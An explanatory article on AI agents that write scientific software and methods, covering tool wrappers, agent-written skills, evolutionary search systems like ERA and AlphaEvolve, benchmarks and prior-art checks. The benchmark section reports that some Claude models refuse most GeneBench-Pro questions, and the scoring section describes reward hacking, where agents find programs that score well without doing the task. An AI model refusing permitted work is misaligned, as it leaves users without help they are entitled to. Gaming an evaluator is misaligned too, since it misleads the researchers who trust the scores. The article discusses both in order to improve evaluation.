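# Scientific methods and software written by AI agents: are they new, and how should they be checked?

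## Using scientific software and writing new methods

Research in genetics, astronomy, climate science and many other fields depends on software. To find which of a million DNA variants are associated with a disease, a geneticist runs a program, usually one that other scientists wrote years ago and that thousands of people have used since. AI systems can now run such programs with little help. They have also begun to write new algorithms, statistical procedures and whole research packages that other people may use.

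The systems that do this are agents. An agent is a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) running in a loop with tools, so it can write code, execute it and act on the results. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into the model and a "harness", the ordinary code that builds the model's prompts, calls outside tools and keeps the loop going until the task is done.

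To illustrate a few more terms, suppose a laboratory wants to count the cells in its microscope images. "This image contains 212 cells" is an answer, whereas a *method* is a general procedure for a class of problems, here counting the cells in any image of that type. An *implementation* is the code that carries out the method. It can be wrong even when the method is sound, for example if it skips the last row of every image. An *evaluator* is a program that runs another program and scores it. Here it might run the counter on 50 images that a technician has counted by hand and report the average error. The *baseline* is the existing method with which people compare the new one, such as the counting program the laboratory already owns. *Held-out data* are data that nobody used to build or select the method, such as another 50 hand-counted images set aside until the end.

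### From running a tool to designing a procedure

An agent's work can range from a single run of someone else's program to a new procedure. The rows of this table are ordered by how much of that work is untested, from least to most.

| What the agent does | What is new | Who has tested what |
|---|---|---|
| Runs an existing tool | The settings and the reading of the output | Developers and users have tested the tool |
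| Chains several tools | The order of the steps and the hand-over between them | Users have tested each tool, but perhaps never this sequence |
| Wraps a tool, or writes a "skill" (instructions for other agents) | A layer of code or text around the tool | Users have tested what is inside the wrapper |
| Ports code to another language | All of the code | Users have tested the algorithm and the original program |
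| Speeds code up | The rewritten parts | Users have tested the slower version |
| Recombines known components | The combination, and any claim about its performance | Earlier researchers have tested each component in other settings |
| Designs a new procedure | The idea, the code and the claim | Nobody but the agent, if it ran any tests |

Mistakes are possible even in the upper rows. ToolUniverse, which Zitnik Lab (2026) describes as an open platform for agents to use scientific tools and databases at scale, gives an agent many programs to combine. But one common genomics file format numbers the letters of a chromosome from 0 and another numbers them from 1, so if an agent passes positions between two correct programs without converting them, every position shifts by one.

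Porting is safer than the amount of new code suggests, because the new program should match the old one, which serves as a trusted "reference implementation." Harvard Physics describes how Siddharth Mishra-Sharma of Anthropic had the model Claude Opus build a cosmology program, working autonomously over several days. The program predicts statistical properties of the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe, and its predictions agree to within one percent with those of CLASS, the reference implementation. It is also differentiable, meaning that it can calculate how its predictions change as the inputs change. These derivatives need a separate check, because they could be wrong even if the predictions are right.

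When an agent speeds up code, its output can also be checked against the slow version, which still runs. But when an agent recombines methods, for example by taking a noise filter from one published method and a clustering step from another, no earlier program produces the output that the combination should give. Someone has to measure how well the combination works against a baseline, on data that played no part in its design. Agents that search through many versions of a program, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, can produce work that falls anywhere in the lower half of the table.

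### One task, two agents

Some proteins switch genes on and off by attaching to DNA at short recurring patterns, called motifs, which are often around ten letters long. A biologist might have 500 stretches of DNA that one of these proteins attaches to, and want to find the motif.

An agent running MEME, a motif-finding program that biologists have used since the 1990s, has to choose how long a motif may be, how many to look for, and whether to search both strands of the DNA. At the command line, MEME searches only the strand in the file by default, so an agent that doesn't change this setting may miss many binding sites. The agent also has to interpret the output. MEME may well return a repetitive stretch such as ACACACAC, which is common all over the genome, and the agent may report it as the protein's binding pattern. Such errors can spoil a study, but they are confined to one run of one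 program, and a colleague who has the command and the data can run MEME again with better settings.

Another agent writes its own program, which counts every eight-letter word in the 500 stretches, calculates how often each would appear by chance, and ranks the words by how unlikely their counts are. Here the algorithm may be wrong, because many proteins bind sites that differ by a letter or two. Their sites are then spread over dozens of words, and no single word stands out.

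The code may also be wrong, even when the idea is good. The DNA word TGACGTCA reads the same on both strands, so a program that scans both strands and adds up the hits counts each site twice. If 10 sites are expected by chance and there are actually 20, a standard test (the Poisson distribution) gives a probability of about 0.0035 for a count that high. The program instead compares 40 hits with an expected 20, which gives a probability of about 0.00005. Symmetrical words like this therefore move to the top of the list, and the program shows no error message.

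Finally, the claim may be wrong. The agent tried its program on only one protein with a rigid eight-letter pattern, but the documentation recommends the program for any protein.

The double counting would be a nuisance in a single study, but in a shared tool it biases every study the same way. Ten laboratories studying ten proteins will all find too many symmetrical motifs, and their agreement will look like replication. Pooling the ten results does not help, because averaging only removes errors that point in different directions. Old programs have bugs too, but users have had three decades to find MEME's and only an afternoon to find those in the agent's program.

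### What GeneBench-Pro measures

Most evaluations of agents in science test tool-using agents, which do their analysis with software that people have already written and tested. *GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026), a demanding recent example from OpenAI, contains 129 problems in genomics and neighbouring fields. In each problem, the agent receives messy data files and a short prompt that defines a quantity to estimate. The agent chooses the analysis, and its workspace includes the usual scientific Python libraries and standard genomics programs such as PLINK 2.0 and bedtools.

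One of the problems concerns a recessive disease, where a child is at risk only if both parents carry a faulty copy of the gene. The agent gets five tables and must estimate the risk that remains for a couple when one of them has tested negative as a carrier. Some signals in the raw test data look like a deletion in the gene but aren't, and an agent that accepts them counts non-carriers as carriers. The test's sensitivity also varies with ancestry, so an agent that uses a single pooled figure misses carriers in one group. Only some of the potential partners have test results, but the estimate must cover all of them. A mistake on any of these points makes the final number wrong.

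Li and Ho call such points decision points. The problems have between 3 and 13 of them, with a median of 6. Li and Ho simulated all the data, which let them check that plausible but wrong analyses give clearly different answers and that small differences in judgement, such as a slightly stricter quality filter, do not. Grading is pass or fail on the final answer. Outside experts reviewed 82 of the problems, and according to OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026), they estimated that a typical one would take a human expert 20 to 40 hours.

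In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28.7% of the time, or 31.5% in its "Pro" mode. The best model from another company, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 16.0%. OpenAI thought then that models might saturate the benchmark by the end of the year. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September announcement of its next model, reports 37.1% for the new model and 32.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a gain of 4.8 points. GPT-5.6 Sol's score is higher there than in June, so the two sets of scores are not strictly comparable. The comparison leaves out Anthropic's Claude Fable models because they refuse most of the questions.

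These scores are informative about judgement in data analysis. Li and Ho found that models often notice a warning sign in the data but don't change the analysis in response. When GPT-5.6 Sol did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, it had often chosen a more suitable known method. In one drug-response problem, both used textbook methods. GPT-5.5 fitted a conventional survival model, while GPT-5.6 Sol used one that allows for how a patient's condition affects the decision to treat and how the treatment then affects the condition.

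The scores provide little evidence about how well agents write new methods, which Li and Ho did not design them to measure. They required the intended solution of every problem to use standard or well-supported methods. A script passes if its number is right, even if it would crash on any other dataset. An agent that invented a better estimator would get no extra credit, and could fail if the estimate fell outside the tolerance. The agents do write a fair amount of code, since the problems do not depend on the specialist programs, and a coding mistake can make their answer wrong. SciCode, a benchmark on which Epoch AI reports results, tests coding more directly. Scientists break a research problem into parts, and the model's Python code for each part has to pass test cases. As with Li and Ho's problems, a person decides in advance what the code should compute.

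The review of GeneBench-Pro also found a sound method that had been implemented incorrectly. One problem called for LD score regression (LDSC), an established way of estimating how far two traits share genetic causes. A reviewer found that the code behind the official answer was "not implementing actual LDSC". It had the wrong value for one quantity in the formula, and it gave all data points equal weight, whereas the method weights them differently. Li and Ho corrected the code. Without that correction, any agent that applied the method properly could have failed the problem.

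### Turning papers into tools

Many papers come with public code that is hard to install and run. Agents can turn that code into a tool that a person or another agent can call. This is more than using a program but less than inventing one, because the scientific method comes from the original researchers and the agent supplies the code around it.

*LLM Agents Making Agent Tools* (Wölflein, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) presents ToolMaker, a system that writes a Python function to perform a task using the software in a code repository. The user supplies a sentence describing the task, the repository's address, and a list of inputs with one example value for each. ToolMaker installs the software in a clean, reproducible environment, reads through the repository, writes the function, and runs it on the example. The language model then judges whether the result looks plausible, without ever seeing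 the correct output. If the result doesn't look plausible, the model diagnoses the fault and rewrites the function, as often as necessary.

To test the tools, Wölflein and colleagues wrote 124 checks covering 15 tasks, mostly medical, and ran every tool on two or three inputs that ToolMaker had not seen. A tool counted as correct only if it passed all its checks. ToolMaker got 12 of the 15 right, at an average cost of $0.94 per tool. The baseline, a general software-engineering agent called OpenHands, got 3. Both used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the absolute numbers are out of date. The choice of repositories also made the test favourable, because the researchers had picked only code that they could install and run themselves.

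One of the failures offers a lesson that applies whatever the model. The tool predicts which parts of a protein touch each other from the protein's sequence. It worked on two test inputs but failed on the third, which contained a placeholder symbol that was absent from the user's example. When Wölflein and colleagues added the symbol to the example and ran ToolMaker again, the new tool passed all the tests. ToolMaker had originally written code for the example it was given and checked it on that same example, so the check could not reveal the problem.

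*Paper2Agent* (Miao, Davis et al., 2025) uses a stricter test. Its system also extracts tools from a paper's code, but a testing agent runs each tool on example data and compares the output with the original code's results. Once the two match, the system locks the tool so that all later users run the same code. The system took about three hours on a laptop to make 22 tools from the code for AlphaGenome, a model that predicts the effects of DNA mutations.

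Miao and colleagues then tested the agents on 15 questions from AlphaGenome's tutorial and 15 new ones, and checked their answers against those people got by running the original code. The agent with the ready-made tools answered all 30 correctly. Claude Code, a coding agent with the same repository but no ready-made tools, answered 9 of the tutorial questions and 12 of the new ones correctly. The sample is small and covers only one piece of software, but the gap is wide, and it favours reusing a fixed, tested tool over having an agent work from the repository afresh each time.

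Even when a tool works correctly, the agent still has to interpret its output. Miao and colleagues asked their agent why a particular genetic variant is associated with high cholesterol, and it picked out the gene *SORT1*, whereas the original AlphaGenome paper had emphasised *CELSR2* and *PSRC1*. They present this as a strength because it lets users re-examine published conclusions. But the evidence for *SORT1* is weaker than this suggests. All three genes had extreme scores, with *SORT1* slightly less extreme than the other two, and Miao and colleagues say it is hard to identify the causal gene in such a region with confidence.

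Another limit of matching the original output is that the wrapper inherits the original's flaws. Miao and colleagues say their system cannot make a reliable tool from code that is incomplete or contains unresolved errors. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) warns that an agent built from a paper may apply the method beyond its limits and present the extrapolation as a valid conclusion.

### Skills that agents write for themselves

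Some of what agents write is mostly instructions. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes an agent skill as written directions for a particular job, including what the output should be, often in no more than a plain text file. A skill might give the order in which to clean and cluster a certain kind of data. Skills are the easiest way to pass on a procedure, and an agent can write one in about a minute.

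Skills written by people help agents much more than skills agents write themselves. In *SkillsBench* (2026), human-curated skills raised agents' success rates by 18.2 to 24.8 percentage points. The benchmark also tested self-written skills by having one session write the skill and a fresh agent, with no access to the writer's reasoning, try the task with it. Success rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skill. *SoK* (2026), a review of agent skills, gives a much smaller average loss for SkillsBench, 1.3 points, so the size of the harm is uncertain. In *FinSkillBench* (2026), which covers investment tasks, agents loaded their self-written skills in nearly every run but rarely became more accurate. The paper contrasts a procedure that an agent has merely written down with a validated skill, which comes with tested scripts and precise guidance on where to find the data.

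Agents can also fail to use good skills. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), agents often didn't load a curated skill that was already in their workspace, and they did worse when they had to find it in a collection of 34,000 skills.

### What "reusable" requires

An agent that has solved one problem has a script that worked once. Before anyone else can use the script as a method, its writer has to supply three more things.

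Documentation should first state which input formats, units and symbols the program accepts, and what it does with anything else. The protein tool that failed on a placeholder would have been easier to use correctly if its documentation had said that it accepted only plain sequences, or if it had stopped with a message saying so.

The description of a method should also state its scope, meaning the class of problems for which it should work and the assumptions behind it. For the home-made motif finder, an accurate statement would be something like "proteins that bind one fixed eight-letter word". Few biologists would want a program with that limit, and stating it helps them find out before they run the program.

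Last, a new method needs results on problems other than the one that prompted it. How different those problems should be depends on the claim. Miao and colleagues' 15 new questions used mutations and tissues that the tutorial did not cover, so they are a fair test of whether the tools run AlphaGenome correctly, but not of whether its predictions about those mutations are true. For the motif finder, good results on another 500 stretches of DNA that bind the same protein would show that the first result was not a fluke. A claim about proteins in general needs tests on other proteins, including some that still bind when a letter of the motif is changed.

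## How agents search for better methods

An agent that writes a motif finder in one afternoon makes a single attempt at the design, perhaps with a few corrections. The best-known methods from agents came from a longer process, in which a model writes hundreds or thousands of versions of a program and another program scores each one. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) calls the problems that suit this process "scorable tasks", meaning tasks for which software can compute how good a solution is.

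### The loop

Counting cells in microscope images is a scorable task. A person describes the problem and supplies the 50 hand-counted images, the evaluator, and usually a starting program, which can be crude. A language model reads all this and writes a changed version of the program, called a candidate. The evaluator runs the candidate and returns a number, the search score. The system stores the candidate if it is worth keeping. It then picks one of the stored programs and shows it to the model, with its score and any error messages, and the model writes another version. This continues until time or money runs out.

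```
given: problem description, evaluator, starting program, budget

archive = [starting program, with its score]
repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent    = choose a program from the archive
    candidate = model rewrites parent, given the problem,
                the parent's score and its error messages
    score     = evaluator runs candidate
    decide whether candidate goes into the archive
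return the program with the best score
```

The model usually stays the same throughout, so all the progress is in the archive. The result is an ordinary program that people can read and run without the model. Systems differ mainly in how they choose the parent and what they add to the archive.

### What the systems keep and revise

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, showed that the loop could produce results new to mathematicians. The user wrote most of the program, and the model rewrote one short function in it. FunSearch kept the better versions in several separate groups and showed the model a couple of them at a time as examples to improve on. It found an answer to one problem, a record-sized "cap set" in eight dimensions, which is a collection of grid points with no three in a line. It also found a method, a rule for packing items into bins as they arrive.

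AlphaEvolve, its successor from 2025, can edit much longer programs and maintains a population of them. Each prompt contains a parent program and several others from the population, and the model proposes edits to the parent. AlphaEvolve keeps some lower-scoring programs if they work differently from the top scorers, because a mediocre program may contain an idea that proves useful later. AlphaEvolve used this kind of search to find a scheme for multiplying 4-by-4 matrices with 48 multiplications.

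Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), the system that Aygün and colleagues built, discards nothing. It arranges the candidates in a tree, in which each new candidate is a child of the program that the model revised. ERA then has to decide which program to revise next. If it always took the best one, it could get stuck on a design with no room left for improvement, but if it treated all of them equally, it would spend most of its effort on poor programs. It therefore picks the candidate *u* with the highest value of

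```
RankScore(u)  +  c × P(u) × √N / (1 + V(u))
```

- RankScore(*u*) is the candidate's place in the ranking, from 0 for the worst score to 1 for the best. With |T| candidates in the tree, it equals (rank − 1) / (|T| − 1), where the worst has rank 1.
- V(*u*) is a visit count. It starts at 1 and rises by 1 whenever the candidate gains a descendant.
- N is the sum of V over all the candidates.
- P(*u*) equals 1/|T|, so it is the same for every candidate.
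- *c* is a constant that sets how much the search favours candidates with few descendants.

Suppose the search began with program A, revised it into B, and then revised B four times to produce C, D, E and F. The visit counts of these six candidates add up to 15. With *c* = 1, the part of the bonus that all candidates share is √15 / 6, or 0.645.

| Candidate | Score on the task | RankScore | V | Bonus | Total |
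|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.0 | 6 | 0.645 / 7 = 0.09 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.80 | 1.0 | 5 | 0.645 / 6 = 0.11 | 1.11 |
| C | 0.78 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.645 / 2 = 0.32 | **1.12** |
| D | 0.70 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| E | 0.65 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| F | 0.60 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.52 |

ERA revises C, although B has the better score, because four revisions of B have failed to improve on it and ERA hasn't yet tried revising C. The new program adds one to the visit counts of C, B and A. If it scores badly, ERA goes back to revising B.

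Because the formula uses ranks, the same value of *c* can work for tasks with very different scales. The size of a lead doesn't affect the ranks, so ERA would still have chosen C if C had scored 0.71. Aygün and colleagues adapted the rule from AlphaZero, a program that plays board games. AlphaZero searches down from the top of its tree, whereas ERA compares every candidate in the tree, because a model could revise any of them in an unlimited number of ways. On 16 practice competitions from the data-science site Kaggle, ERA ranked higher than the best of 1,000 separate attempts by a model.

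Ideas for revisions can come from users or from published research. ERA's users can give it advice, add a summary of a published method to the prompt, or have a search engine find one. When Aygün and colleagues used ERA to build a general forecasting program, the program's error (relative to a simple seasonal forecast) fell from 0.82 to 0.77 after they allowed more configurations and advised ERA to use a library of public holidays. DeepEvolve, which Gang Liu and colleagues presented in 2025, makes literature search part of an AlphaEvolve-style loop. In each round it plans research questions about the current program, looks for relevant papers and proposes a change. It then writes the code for the change, often across several files, and debugs the code before the evaluator scores the new program. Because it searches in every round, it can choose what to read based on how earlier candidates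 performed.

### Forty methods for combining single-cell data

One of ERA's main tests involved data from single-cell RNA sequencing, which measures how active each gene is in each of thousands of cells. Laboratories use different machines and chemicals, so their measurements differ even when the cells are alike. "Batch integration" removes these technical differences so that scientists can analyse the data together. Correcting too little leaves the cells grouped by laboratory, and correcting too much blurs different types of cell together. Nearly 300 tools for batch integration already exist.

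The baseline was the leaderboard of OpenProblems, a public benchmark with six human and mouse datasets containing about 1.7 million cells. Some of its 13 metrics measure how well a method removes technical differences, and the others measure how well it preserves biological ones. Control methods set the top and bottom of the scale for each metric. A method's overall score is the average of its 78 results (13 metrics on 6 datasets), and any result it fails to produce counts as zero.

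Aygün and colleagues kept those six datasets out of the search. They drew two separate samples of 20,000 cells from a seventh dataset. ERA tried to raise its score on the first sample. When the researchers ran the same search several times, they used the second sample to choose among the results. Each search produced 500 candidates and took about seven hours. The researchers ran only the chosen programs on the OpenProblems data.

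The researchers gave ERA 87 different starting points, nearly all of them descriptions of a method or a combination of methods. Forty of the resulting programs beat every published method on the leaderboard. The best program scored 14% higher overall than ComBat, the top published method. This program began as a version of BBKNN, an existing method that links each cell to the most similar cells in every batch. At attempt 429, ERA changed it to apply ComBat first. ComBat removes differences that affect a whole batch, which leaves BBKNN to deal with the more local ones. The researchers then edited the code by hand and found that the ComBat step was critical to the gain and also improved the published version of BBKNN.

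ERA's programs also improved on published methods whose settings the researchers had optimised automatically, so ERA had done more than adjust settings. The test cells were new, so the programs could not have scored better by fitting the peculiarities of the search data. But the prompt included code for the evaluation metrics, so the search could still adapt to how the benchmark scored methods. A University of Virginia researcher who has built tools for both single-cell analysis and disease forecasting commented on the preprint in *Single-cell analysis and infectious disease forecasting* (2025). The researcher thought the single-cell gains "appear real and meaningful", but cautioned that methods at the top of a leaderboard do not always hold up on other datasets or in applied work.

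### Fourteen COVID-19 models and a live season

The second main test used the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) coordinates. Every week, dozens of teams forecast new hospital admissions in 52 states and territories for the current week and the next three, giving a range of possible values with probabilities attached. The weighted interval score penalises ranges that are too wide or that miss the outcome, so lower is better. The baseline was the hub's ensemble, which combines the teams' forecasts and has historically been the strongest forecast.

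Aygün and colleagues made two comparisons with the ensemble, the first covering the 2024–25 season. For each forecasting period, they ran ERA to select a model on the preceding six weeks of data, then used that model to forecast. These forecasts scored 26 on average, against 29 for the ensemble, an improvement of about 10%.

The 14 models come from the second comparison, which was much shorter. The researchers had ERA rebuild eight of the teams' models from their brief public descriptions, combine them in pairs, and try some new designs. They chose the programs on six weeks of data, from February 22 to March 29, 2025, and tested them on the next three forecast dates, April 5 to 19. Fourteen did better than the ensemble. The test includes 624 forecasts (3 dates, 4 horizons and 52 places), but an unusual April could have affected most of them in the same way, so it is weaker evidence than 624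 independent forecasts would be.

Both comparisons were retrospective and used data available on May 1, 2025. Hospitals often report late or correct their figures, so ERA's models may have had cleaner data than the teams had when they submitted their forecasts. The Virginia researcher was more reserved about the results for this reason. The researcher had seen models that looked strong on past data fail in real time, and wanted live tests before anyone called the work a breakthrough.

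Google has since run such a test, submitting weekly flu forecasts to the CDC from November 2025 and later adding COVID-19 and RSV, another respiratory virus. In April, Google Research (2026) reported that its forecasts were at or near the top of the public leaderboards for flu and COVID-19. In May, when *Nature* published the ERA paper, *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* (Dorfman and Brenner, 2026) reported that the forecasts had the best season-averaged accuracy for all three viruses, ahead of the CDC's ensembles.

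This is much better evidence, because nobody could have fitted the models to outcomes that had not happened yet. But it is not fully independent. Nicholas Reich of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, who runs the flu and COVID-19 leaderboards, is a consultant on Google's project, and Dorfman and Brenner list him among the leaders of its forecasting work. The margins are also hard to compare with the earlier 26 against 29, because Google Research ranked the live forecasts on a logarithmic scale, where a 20% error counts about the same in a small state as in California. Neither announcement links the live forecasts to particular models among the 14, so the season tests ERA as a way to build forecasters more than it tests those programs.

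### How much came from combining published methods

To combine two methods, Aygün and colleagues had a model describe the methods' similarities and differences, then told ERA to join the best parts of both. Most of the winning programs came from this process.

| Where the idea came from | Single-cell programs that beat the leaderboard | COVID-19 programs that beat the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| One existing method, or no advice | 6 of 11 | 1 of 8 |
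| Two methods combined | 29 of 55 | 10 of 28 |
| Gemini Deep Research (AI literature search) | 4 of 9 | 2 |
| AI co-scientist (AI idea generator) | 1 of 12 | 1 |

In the single-cell test, combinations made up nearly three quarters of the winners, but mainly because the researchers tried so many. The success rate was 53% for combinations and 55% for programs that started from one method or none. Of the 55 combinations, 24 beat both parents and another 22 beat one. Seven did worse than a control that performs no integration.

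Combining methods seems to have helped more with COVID-19 forecasts, where 11 of the 28 combinations beat both parents. The two parents that appeared most often in those 11 were one that forecasts from historical averages for the time of year and one that extrapolates from recent weeks. Their weaknesses are complementary, since a seasonal average doesn't account for an unusual winter and a recent trend doesn't show when a wave will turn.

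The table understates how much recombination there was. The best single-cell program is listed under "one existing method", but it combines two, because the researchers asked only for BBKNN and the search added ComBat unprompted. The AI-generated ideas were sometimes bolder. One led to a successful COVID-19 model that simulates thousands of possible futures, including the arrival of new variants. But only 5 of the 21 AI-generated ideas for single-cell data beat the leaderboard.

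### Methods and single solutions

ERA also produced a method that is easy to reuse. Scientists often compute integrals in Python with `quad()`, a function based on software from the 1980s, but it can give wrong answers for functions that oscillate forever. Aygün and colleagues collected 38 such integrals with known answers, used 19 for the search and set 19 aside. The program that ERA found cuts the infinite range into pieces, integrates each piece with `quad()`, and estimates their sum with Euler's transformation, an 18th-century technique. It got 17 of the 19 held-out integrals right to within 3%, while `quad()` alone failed on all 19.

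The new program first tries `quad()` and switches to the special treatment only if `quad()` returns a large error estimate or fails. This makes it a safe replacement in ordinary cases. But if `quad()` returns a wrong answer with a small error estimate, the new program will return it too.

AlphaEvolve has been used to find both methods and single solutions. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the system's first year, reports that the system improved DeepConsensus, a model that corrects DNA sequencing errors. The improvement reduced errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. The improved model is a reusable method because it can correct new sequencing data.

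Another project concerned power grids, whose operators need generator settings that meet demand without exceeding physical limits. AlphaEvolve modified a neural network that proposes such settings, raising the share of workable proposals from 14% to over 88%. The improved network is also reusable, although these figures measure only whether the settings are workable, and operators also want them to be cheap.

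AlphaEvolve also designed circuits for simulating molecules on Google's Willow quantum processor, and these circuits had a tenth of the error of conventionally optimised ones. They are closer to single solutions than to general methods, because a chemist with a different molecule would probably have to run the search again.

There is less evidence for these three results than for ERA's. Google DeepMind reports one headline figure for each, but doesn't describe the test data or say how many other projects failed.

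### Faster calculations for particle physics

The *Physics World* article *AI agents act as search tool for more efficient collider physics calculations* (Wehlen, November 2026) reports that algorithms proposed by language models can make calculations of scattering amplitudes more efficient. Physicists use these amplitudes to work out how likely a particle collision is to have a particular outcome. They need to compute them on an enormous scale. CMS, an experiment at CERN, expects to simulate about 79 billion collisions a year in a future run of the collider.

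*Scattering Amplitudes as Programs* (Gu and Krippendorf, 2026) describes three searches for faster or simpler ways to calculate amplitudes. The problem suits the loop well because different formulas can give the same amplitude with very different amounts of work. A coding agent that runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol edits a program, then tests and repairs it before submitting it. An evaluator that the agent cannot alter then compares the program's output with trusted values, in most cases to within one part in a million. Programs that fail score zero. The three searches produced 115 candidates in about eight hours of agent time, at a cost equivalent to $112. All but one passed the correctness checks, largely because the agent had already tested its own work.

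In one search, the agent tried to speed up calculations of collisions involving many gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. The final program was on average 805 times as fast as the starting one, but the starting program was a plain Python version of a standard technique, which Gu and Krippendorf had deliberately not optimised. The agent moved through several known techniques to a known formula, then reorganised it so that the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of gluons. The resulting method is reusable but narrow. It applies when all the gluons with one direction of spin are next to each other in the calculation's ordering, and the program uses slower methods for other arrangements.

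Another search covered 20 kinds of collision, with a score based on the number of arithmetic operations. The total number of operations fell from 195 million to 4.1 million, a factor of 48. The running time, which the agent was never shown, fell by a factor of only 5.9. Both are real improvements, but a physicist waiting for a simulation cares about the running time.

Gu and Krippendorf also compared this program with two that physicists already use. For a collision involving six gluons, it was 277 times as fast as Comix, part of the Sherpa package, and 13.7 times slower than compiled code from MadGraph. The comparison with Comix favours the new program, because the test required an exact sum over all the particles' possible colours (the strong force's version of charge) and spins, whereas Comix is designed to sample them. The search produced reusable code for one step of simulating a collision,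 but the test left out the other steps, and nobody has yet shown that the code makes a full simulation faster. Gu and Krippendorf say the next task is to build the best ideas into the existing packages.

### What the score has to do

The loop depends on scoring each candidate quickly. ERA's single-cell searches took about 50 seconds per candidate. If each candidate had needed a week-long laboratory experiment, testing 500 of them one after another would have taken almost ten years.

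The score also has to be automatic, since nobody could grade thousands of programs by hand. Writing one can take a lot of expertise. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Aygün and colleagues give the example of cosmic strings, hypothetical defects in space that would emit gravitational waves. Physicists wanted an exact formula for the radiation and had no correct one to compare candidates with, but they could calculate individual values numerically to high precision. The score measured how closely a proposed formula matched those values at randomly chosen settings, and the search found six formulas that worked. Aygün and colleagues say users should expect to revise the score when a search misses what they wanted.

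The most difficult requirement is that a program should not be able to score well without doing the task properly. If all 50 images in the cell-counting task contain about 200 cells, a program that always prints "200" will have a low average error. An agent may arrive at such a program without trying to cheat, or it may look for loopholes, which researchers call reward hacking. Gu and Krippendorf anticipated that a program could appear to use fewer arithmetic operations by doing them in a form that their counter misses, so their evaluator rejects any program that does this.

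Other wrong solutions are harder to foresee. In a study that Aygün and colleagues describe, ERA had to model the neural activity of a simulated zebrafish. With no restrictions, it found models that predicted the activity well using statistical shortcuts. When the researchers gave it the wiring diagram of the fish's brain, it recovered the mechanisms that produced the activity. The researchers could check this because they knew how the simulated fish worked.

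## Testing whether an agent-made method is new

The best program from a long search may be a design that somebody published years ago, or a combination of two published methods, like ERA's top single-cell program. Such a program can still be useful. But anyone who says that an agent has "discovered a new method" is answering three questions at once, and the answers often differ.

It is hardest to establish whether the method is new to the agent. In *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026) use the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's distinction between ideas that are new to whoever has them and ideas that are new in history. They count an agent's idea as new to the agent if it differs from everything the agent tried earlier in the same run. Researchers can measure that, but it doesn't account for what the model learned in training. If the training data included a paper on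 cell counting, the model may reproduce the paper's method on its first attempt, and someone who sees only the program cannot tell whether the method came from the paper.

Anyone with enough patience can investigate whether the method is new to the literature, because the answer depends on what other people have published. Finding out whether it is better than existing methods requires measurement. A laboratory that replaces its cell counter with a better one gains just as much if the agent copied the better one from a textbook. A journal editor, or someone judging how inventive AI has become, also needs to know whether the method is new.

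### How to search for earlier versions

A search for prior art, meaning earlier work that already contains the idea, should start from a precise statement of the claim, including the inputs for which the method works. Searching for the method's name rarely helps, because the agent may have made it up. For example, an agent might present "basin separation" as its own way of splitting touching cells in images, when image analysts have for decades called the same procedure the watershed method. It is better to search for what the method does, and to include software manuals, old papers and neighbouring fields.

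The next step is to break the method into components, working from the code because the agent's description of it may be wrong. Removing or replacing one component at a time shows which ones affect the results. A new component that has no effect counts for little in judging whether the method is new.

The next step is to compare each component with known methods. This may show that an earlier method has the same components in the same arrangement, that only the combination is new, or that one component has no precedent. Occasionally, the whole structure is unfamiliar and the usual list of components doesn't apply.

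Finally, specialists should look at the method. They can recognise an old idea in new notation, and they know of unpublished results. Finding no prior art is only weak evidence that none exists, but the evidence is stronger when specialists have looked.

### Forty-eight multiplications

AlphaEvolve's scheme for multiplying 4-by-4 matrices (grids of numbers) led to a dispute about prior art whose outcome depended on assumptions. The schoolbook method needs 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4-by-4 matrix is a 2-by-2 arrangement of 2-by-2 blocks, so applying his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. When Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in 2025, it presented the new scheme, which takes 48, as the first improvement on Strassen's approach in 56 years.

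Readers soon pointed to older schemes that needed 48 or fewer. In 1968 Shmuel Winograd had published a shortcut for multiplying a row *x* by a column *y*, which is how each entry of the answer arises:

```
x1·y1 + x2·y2 + x3·y3 + x4·y4
   =  (x1 + y2)(x2 + y1) + (x3 + y4)(x4 + y3)
      − x1·x2 − x3·x4 − y1·y2 − y3·y4
```

The two bracketed products are different for each of the 16 entries, which makes 32 multiplications. Each of the other products involves only one row or one column, so it can be computed once and reused. There are two for each of the four rows and two for each of the four columns, which adds 16 multiplications and brings the total to 48. Two years later, Abraham Waksman reduced the total to 46.

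However, multiplying out the first pair of brackets gives y2·x2, while the correct answer contains x2·y2. These are equal if the entries are numbers, but not always if the entries are blocks of a larger matrix. Unlike AlphaEvolve's scheme, Winograd's and Waksman's therefore cannot be applied level by level to large matrices, which is what makes Strassen's method valuable.

Google DeepMind's earlier system AlphaTensor had already found a scheme with 47 multiplications in 2022. That scheme works level by level, but only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Soon after AlphaEvolve's scheme appeared, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic transformed it into one that does not need complex numbers.

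| Scheme | Multiplications | Entries for which it works | Usable level by level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd, 1968 | 48 | Numbers whose order doesn't matter | No |
| Strassen, 1969 (applied twice) | 49 | Any | Yes |
| Waksman, 1970 | 46 | Numbers whose order doesn't matter, with division by 2 | No |
| AlphaTensor, 2022 | 47 | Arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0 | Yes |
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 48 | Complex numbers | Yes |
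| Dumas and colleagues, 2025 | 48 | Any that allow division by 2 | Yes |

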